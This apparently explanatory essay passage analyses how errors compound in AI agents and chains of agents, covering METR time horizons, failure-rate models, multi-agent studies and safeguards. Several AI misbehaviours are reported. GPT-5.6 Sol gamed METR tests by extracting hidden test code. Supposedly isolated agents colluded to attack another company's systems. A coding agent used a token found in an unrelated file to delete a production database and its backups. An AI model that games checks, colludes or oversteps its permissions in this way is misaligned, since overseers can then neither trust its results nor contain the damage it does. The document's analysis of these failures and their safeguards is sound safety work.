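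Lasting damage can accumulate even when outages don't overlap. Suppose each outage does one unit of damage, and a share k of all earlier damage remains when the next one comes. The total approaches 1/(1 − k), the same formula as for the expected size of a cascade. That is 2 units if half the damage heals between outages, and 20 if only 5% does. For email or flights, k is close to zero because service resumes, but it is unknown for public trust or for the exhaustion of staff who install fixes every night. Server restart times don't measure these slower harms, which are central to Kasirzadeh's argument.

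Five quick repairs are also too few to show that long outages are rare. Even if the five outages were independent, their quick repair would be consistent with as many as 45% of such outages lasting much longer. Each repair also depended on something that still worked. AWS engineers had to repair some of their internal tools before they could continue with the recovery. Hospitals could fall back on paper because enough staff still knew how to use it. An outage that also disabled the repair tools, the power supply or the telephones could last far longer than a day. This seems the most plausible way for a technical failure to become the kind of shock that Kasirzadeh has in mind.

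The outages are also weak evidence for her hypothesis, because AI played such a small part in them. They were failures of queries, queues, routers and patches. Recovery was possible because the data survived. Microsoft's delayed email, for example, stayed in queues and eventually arrived. Deletions by AI agents are a different kind of problem, because restarting a server cannot bring back deleted records.

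## Errors that spread through chains of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps. It might search a database, edit a file, run a program and pass the result to another agent. Each step uses the results of earlier ones, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

Even a small error rate per step seems to rule out long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time gets 100 steps in a row right only about 37% of the time (0.99^100), and 1,000 steps only 0.004% of the time.

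The calculation assumes that nobody corrects errors and that errors are independent. Both assumptions are usually wrong. If a checker inspects every step, catches a share d of the errors, and has the agent redo those steps correctly, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 1% × (1 − d).

| Share of errors caught | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

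The same table applies to an agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes, but the checker has to make different mistakes from the agent. If half of the agent's errors come from misunderstandings that the checker shares, a checker that catches 90% of the other half catches only 45% of all errors, and the success rate drops from 90% to 58%.

An agent completes more tasks when its errors cluster in some tasks than when they are spread evenly across all of them. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with an error rate of 0.1% per step, and half are hard, with a rate of 1.9%. The average rate is 1%, and the agent completes 90% of the easy 100-step tasks and 15% of the hard ones, or 53% overall. If every task had a 1% error rate per step, it would complete only 37%.

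### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to time instead of steps. He used results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR had AI agents attempt 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, and estimated how long each task takes people. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a task takes people when the agent is expected to succeed at it half the time.

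Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute of work that a human would need. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

where H is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Setting S(t) equal to a required success rate p and solving for t gives a horizon of H × ln(p)/ln(0.5). For 80%, that is 0.322 × H.

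In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If the failure rate were constant throughout a task, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* reports a measured 80% horizon of just over three hours.

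Results for other models differ from the prediction in the same direction. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that models' 80% time horizons, the length of task they complete with 80% success, were 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons. A constant failure rate would make them only 3.1 times shorter.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the constant failure rate after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The curve is S(t) = 2^(−(t/H)^k). At k = 1 it is the half-life model, and below 1 the failure rate falls as the task proceeds. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table applies both versions to a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

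| Required success rate | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second |

The figure reported for Mythos lies between the two predictions at 80%, and a k of about 0.7 would match it.

The last two rows are untested extrapolations. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Ord adds that another curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. A company that needs 99% reliability therefore can't work out the 99% horizon from the 50% one.

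### How firm the 16 hours are

METR warns that the tasks it used for Mythos can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. If Mythos's true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours, the half-life model fits it even worse.

Cheating makes the measurement even harder. In a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model exploited faults in the test environment and extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated runs with cheating.

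Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a newer update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR has added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months.

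If that week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a constant failure rate would put the 99.9% horizon at about 3.5 minutes. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the 99.9% horizon would take nearly three years to reach today's 50% horizon. With k at 0.6, it would take nearly five years.

### A falling failure rate or a mixture of tasks?

Agents may not become more reliable as they work, even though Hamilton's curve suggests they do. Ord noted in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern.

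Suppose half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 4.5 hours, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 125 hours. The failure rate is constant within each task. But averaged over both kinds, the agent succeeds on half of the 16-hour tasks and 80% of tasks lasting about 3.1 hours, almost exactly the figures for Mythos. Most of the failures on short tasks come from the hard kind, while the agent's successes on the longest tasks are almost all on easy ones.

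Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can always reproduce a curve of the shape METR uses if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Even a failure rate that rises during each task would fit such a curve.

Repeated runs can help tell these explanations apart. If the failure rate is constant within each task, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of the same kind. This also holds when averaging over easy and hard tasks, provided the mix is the same at both lengths. If agents succeed twice at one-hour tasks more often than they succeed once at two-hour tasks, the failure rate rises with task length.

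Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling rate for any model. In METR's older data release, the results for the five strongest models suggested a rising rate. This finding is tentative because it disappeared for the strongest models in the newer release when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. A rising rate could mean that early mistakes make later ones more likely, or just that tasks get harder for an agent faster than they get longer for a person.

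The time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises steadily beyond that. The risk per minute of human work therefore varies with the length of the task.

Retries help less when an agent consistently fails the same tasks than when its failures are random. METR reports that on tasks of 1.5 to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, three attempts with a perfect check would raise its success rate from 50% to 87.5%. If only the mixed third had 50% odds, three attempts would raise the rate to 62.5%, because the agent would still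 fail the tasks it can't do.

Experiments that lengthen the same task give the half-life model more support. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a geometric decline fit the results best, with each additional step removing the same fraction of the remaining success. In the other combinations, success dropped more suddenly, and strong models had near-perfect results up to a critical length. The type of task mattered almost as much as the model.

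Success on real work declines more slowly with task length, but from a lower starting point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If doubling a task's length squared the success rate, 46% would have fallen to 21%. Differences in difficulty between kinds of task could explain the slower decline, since the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing some kinds of code.

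In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that METR's time horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in ordinary work. The gap is real, but the two sets of tasks differ in other ways besides messiness, and OpenAI's task lengths are estimates.

### Teams of agents

Many systems divide a task among several agents, so that one agent's output becomes another's input. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of runs of such systems from seven software frameworks and identified 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results.

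An earlier version of the study used expert human annotators and covered five frameworks and 150 tasks. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the researchers also tried better role descriptions and coordination, but these were not enough to solve the problem. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their conclusion that better models alone will not remove all the failures, because even capable individuals fail in a badly structured organisation.

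*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives percentages for the same categories, with misalignment between agents at 32.3%. Among the individual types, agents ignored the task's instructions in 11.8% of cases, wrongly approved a faulty result in 9.1%, and failed to ask about something unclear in 6.8%. The paper presents these as figures for its own agents, so they are weak evidence of how common each failure is elsewhere. It also found consistently fewer failures with Gemini 3 Flash than with two other models.

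Newer models may well ignore instructions less often than those in the 2025 study, but failures caused by how the agents are organised are more likely to persist. For example, if one agent never passes on a crucial fact, a better model further down the chain still won't have it.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) studies how teams of AI agents are structured. In an independent team, agents work in parallel without communicating. In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the work and monitors progress. In a decentralised team, all the agents debate until they reach a consensus.

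The researchers define two measures of "error amplification". One is the team's error rate divided by that of a single agent. The other estimates how much extra computation failed coordination causes. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites the study's factors of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, but does not specify which measure they refer to.

An independent team's error rate can be 17.2 times a single agent's only if the single agent fails on less than 6% of its tasks, because no team can fail on more than 100%. If single agents failed more often than that, the 17.2 figure must be the other measure. Either way, the centralised teams did better than the independent ones by a factor of about 3.9.

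*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* gives a formula for the probability that a team of agents fails. Suppose n agents each work on one part of a task, each part is wrong with probability p, and one wrong part spoils the result. A team of independent agents fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If an orchestrator catches a share d of the errors, the probability is 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n.

With ten agents and p at 5%, the independent team fails 40% of the time. An orchestrator that catches three quarters of the errors reduces this to 12%, which is still more than twice the 5% failure rate of a single agent doing one part. But a single agent doing all ten parts with the same error rate per part would also fail 40% of the time, so the formula alone is not a reason to avoid dividing a task.

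The formula also assumes that the agents' errors are independent, but the studies of automated trading found that language models often make the same mistakes. Even agents that engineers assume to be isolated may not act independently. METR investigated a July 2026 incident and found that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages and attacked another company's systems together.

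### Following one false statement

Researchers study how an error spreads, separately from how it originates, by planting a false statement in one agent's input and looking for it in the other agents' output. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) split every agent's response into single claims and check each one with fixed rules and a language model. This shows at which agent a falsehood enters, changes or disappears, whereas checking the final answer would show only whether it survived.

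*From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that plainly stated falsehoods hardly ever spread in most of its settings. They spread much more when the researchers disguised them to fit the role of the agent supposedly sending them. The first finding is mildly reassuring about random mistakes, but a model's own errors are often plausible too. Falsehoods also did more damage when they entered through an agent that many others relied on.

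The paper describes the early spread with a simple condition. Let β be the strength with which agents pass a falsehood to their neighbours and δ the rate at which they correct it. The falsehood grows at first if

β × ρ(A) > δ

where A records which agents communicate, and ρ(A), its largest eigenvalue, measures how strongly the connections feed back on one another. The condition resembles the one for a cascade, with βρ(A)/δ in place of the branching number.

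ρ(A) is 4 for five agents that all talk to one another, and 2 if four of them talk only to the fifth. With β = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, the falsehood grows in the first team, where βρ(A) is 0.8 and exceeds δ, but fades in the second, where βρ(A) is only 0.4. In a one-way chain, ρ(A) is zero because nothing returns to an earlier agent. The falsehood can't build up there, but it can still reach the last agent and ruin the report in a single pass.

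A hypothetical chain of four agents shows how that happens. Their task is to plan a lorry route, and someone has planted a false load limit for a bridge, 40 tonnes instead of 4:

1. The research agent copies the limit into its notes without a source.
2. The analysis agent compares it with the lorry's weight of 12 tonnes and concludes that the lorry can cross.
3. The writing agent recommends the route over the bridge and leaves out the load limit, since the report has to be short.
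4. The reviewing agent compares the report with the analysis, finds that they agree and approves it.

Once the second step in a chain has drawn a conclusion from a wrong number, the conclusion must also be corrected. If the third step then produces a report that leaves the number out, a reviewer who reads only the report cannot check it. *From Spark to Fire* reports the same tendency in its experiments, where late corrections became less effective as false context accumulated.

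Errors also spread when nobody has planted them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that forecast the outcomes of prediction markets. In one case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. In another, agents criticised one another's forecasts, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

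These are individual cases, so they do not show how often either failure happens, but they suggest that adding discussion to a chain replaces one kind of error with another. All these experiments also used older models. Newer, more capable ones probably resist plain falsehoods better, but it is harder to guess whether they are better at rejecting a disguised falsehood or just better at building on it.

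### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its main database on 24 April 2026 after one command from a coding agent. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its task was routine work in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.

According to press reports collected by the AI Incident Database, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. To do this, it needed a token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task.

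According to a post on bubbles.town, this token was meant for adding and removing web domains, but it could also delete any volume, including those holding customers' live data. Railway did not ask for confirmation, and it stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so the same command deleted them. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in a 25 April post quoted by AI Incident Database that this took nine seconds.

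PocketOS first used a three-month-old backup and lost reservations and customer sign-ups, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. Railway later restored the data from disaster backups it kept elsewhere. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that recovery took 30 hours, though this figure comes from a vendor's blog. Railway improved its safeguards afterwards, according to the AI Incident Database.

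Nearly all the details of the deletion come from Crane, who had reason to blame his suppliers. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warns that some of them come from the chatbot's own account. That account is least reliable on why the agent acted, because a language model asked to explain an action writes a plausible explanation from the text in front of it, which may not match what produced the action. The token's permissions and the location of the backups are easier to verify, because they are properties of Railway's system.

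The AI model and the ordinary automation both contributed to the damage. An ordinary script with the same token could have deleted the same volume, but it would not have searched unrelated files for a token after an unexpected error. Even after the model found the forgotten token, limiting that token to domains, requiring confirmation or keeping a backup on another volume would each have prevented most of the damage.

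### Checks between steps

Of the remedies, checks act earliest, stopping a mistake before the next agent builds on it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* identifies three places for checks: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for accepting the final result.

One way to reduce these errors is to run each step several times and take a vote, as in *The Six Sigma Agent*. If three agents each have a 1% error rate and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Even if two wrong agents always agree, a majority vote then completes 97% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% for a single agent. But if all three agents share half their errors, the vote completes only about 60%. In both cases, voting takes three times as much computation as using one agent.

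Checks also raise false alarms. If 1% of steps contain an error, and a checker catches 90% of errors but also rejects 2% of correct steps, a 100-step task produces an average of about two false alarms and 0.9 real ones. About two out of three alarms are then false, and whoever handles them may start to ignore them.

A check works best when it brings in information that the agent lacks, such as a program's test results, but the agent must not be able to tamper with the check. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol making intermediate submissions with code that revealed information about a hidden set of tests.

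Many tasks have no such test. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models can't easily catch errors in this kind of work if they have the same weakness as the models they are checking.

*From Spark to Fire* tested a system that traces where each claim came from, verifies doubtful ones and sends the work back when a claim fails. Detecting a falsehood did not reliably stop it from spreading unless the system also isolated it or returned to an earlier state. In the lorry example, a warning about the load limit helps only if the agents also discard the route.

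### Limiting the damage

Narrow permissions limit what an agent's mistakes can affect, but not how often it makes them. A token that could change only web domains would have made the PocketOS deletion impossible. The evidence for narrowing permissions is mainly such cases and simple logic, rather than experiments that compare agents with broad and narrow access.

Narrow permissions are less convenient. Someone has to work out which permissions each task needs, and an agent with too few will stop halfway, so developers have a reason to go back to broad tokens. The limits also have to cover every credential the agent can find, since the PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had given it for the task.

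Mistakes can be undone if actions are reversible. A cloud provider can mark a volume as deleted and keep the data for, say, seven days. This requires extra storage, and a customer who wants data gone immediately has to wait. Railway's disaster backups show that keeping a copy works, but only if the command that deletes the original can't also delete the copy, as happened with the backups stored in the deleted volume. Keeping a copy can't reverse a payment or recall an email that has already gone out.

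Human approval can stop an error before it does damage, but people are slow and get used to saying yes. If a person needs 30 seconds to approve each step, a 100-step task takes 50 minutes of their attention, which defeats much of the purpose of using an agent. With hundreds of agents, requests could also queue up, as they did for Waymo's remote staff during the blackout.

Asking for approval only before deletions, payments and other actions that are hard to reverse takes less of reviewers' time. Even then, a reviewer who sees 50 requests a day, of which one in 1,000 is harmful, will see a harmful one about every 20 working days. The request must also show what the action will do. "Delete volume to fix credentials" sounds harmless, but a request that named the live database and gave the number of customers affected might have made somebody at PocketOS stop.

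Several imperfect safeguards can provide strong protection together. Suppose an agent mistakenly attempts a destructive action in one task out of 1,000. If permissions block 95% of these attempts, a reviewer stops 80% of the rest, and backups repair 99% of what remains, permanent damage occurs once in 10 million tasks. That figure holds only if the safeguards fail independently. At PocketOS, an agent used a single token to bypass the permissions and delete the nearest backups, and no reviewer checked the action first.
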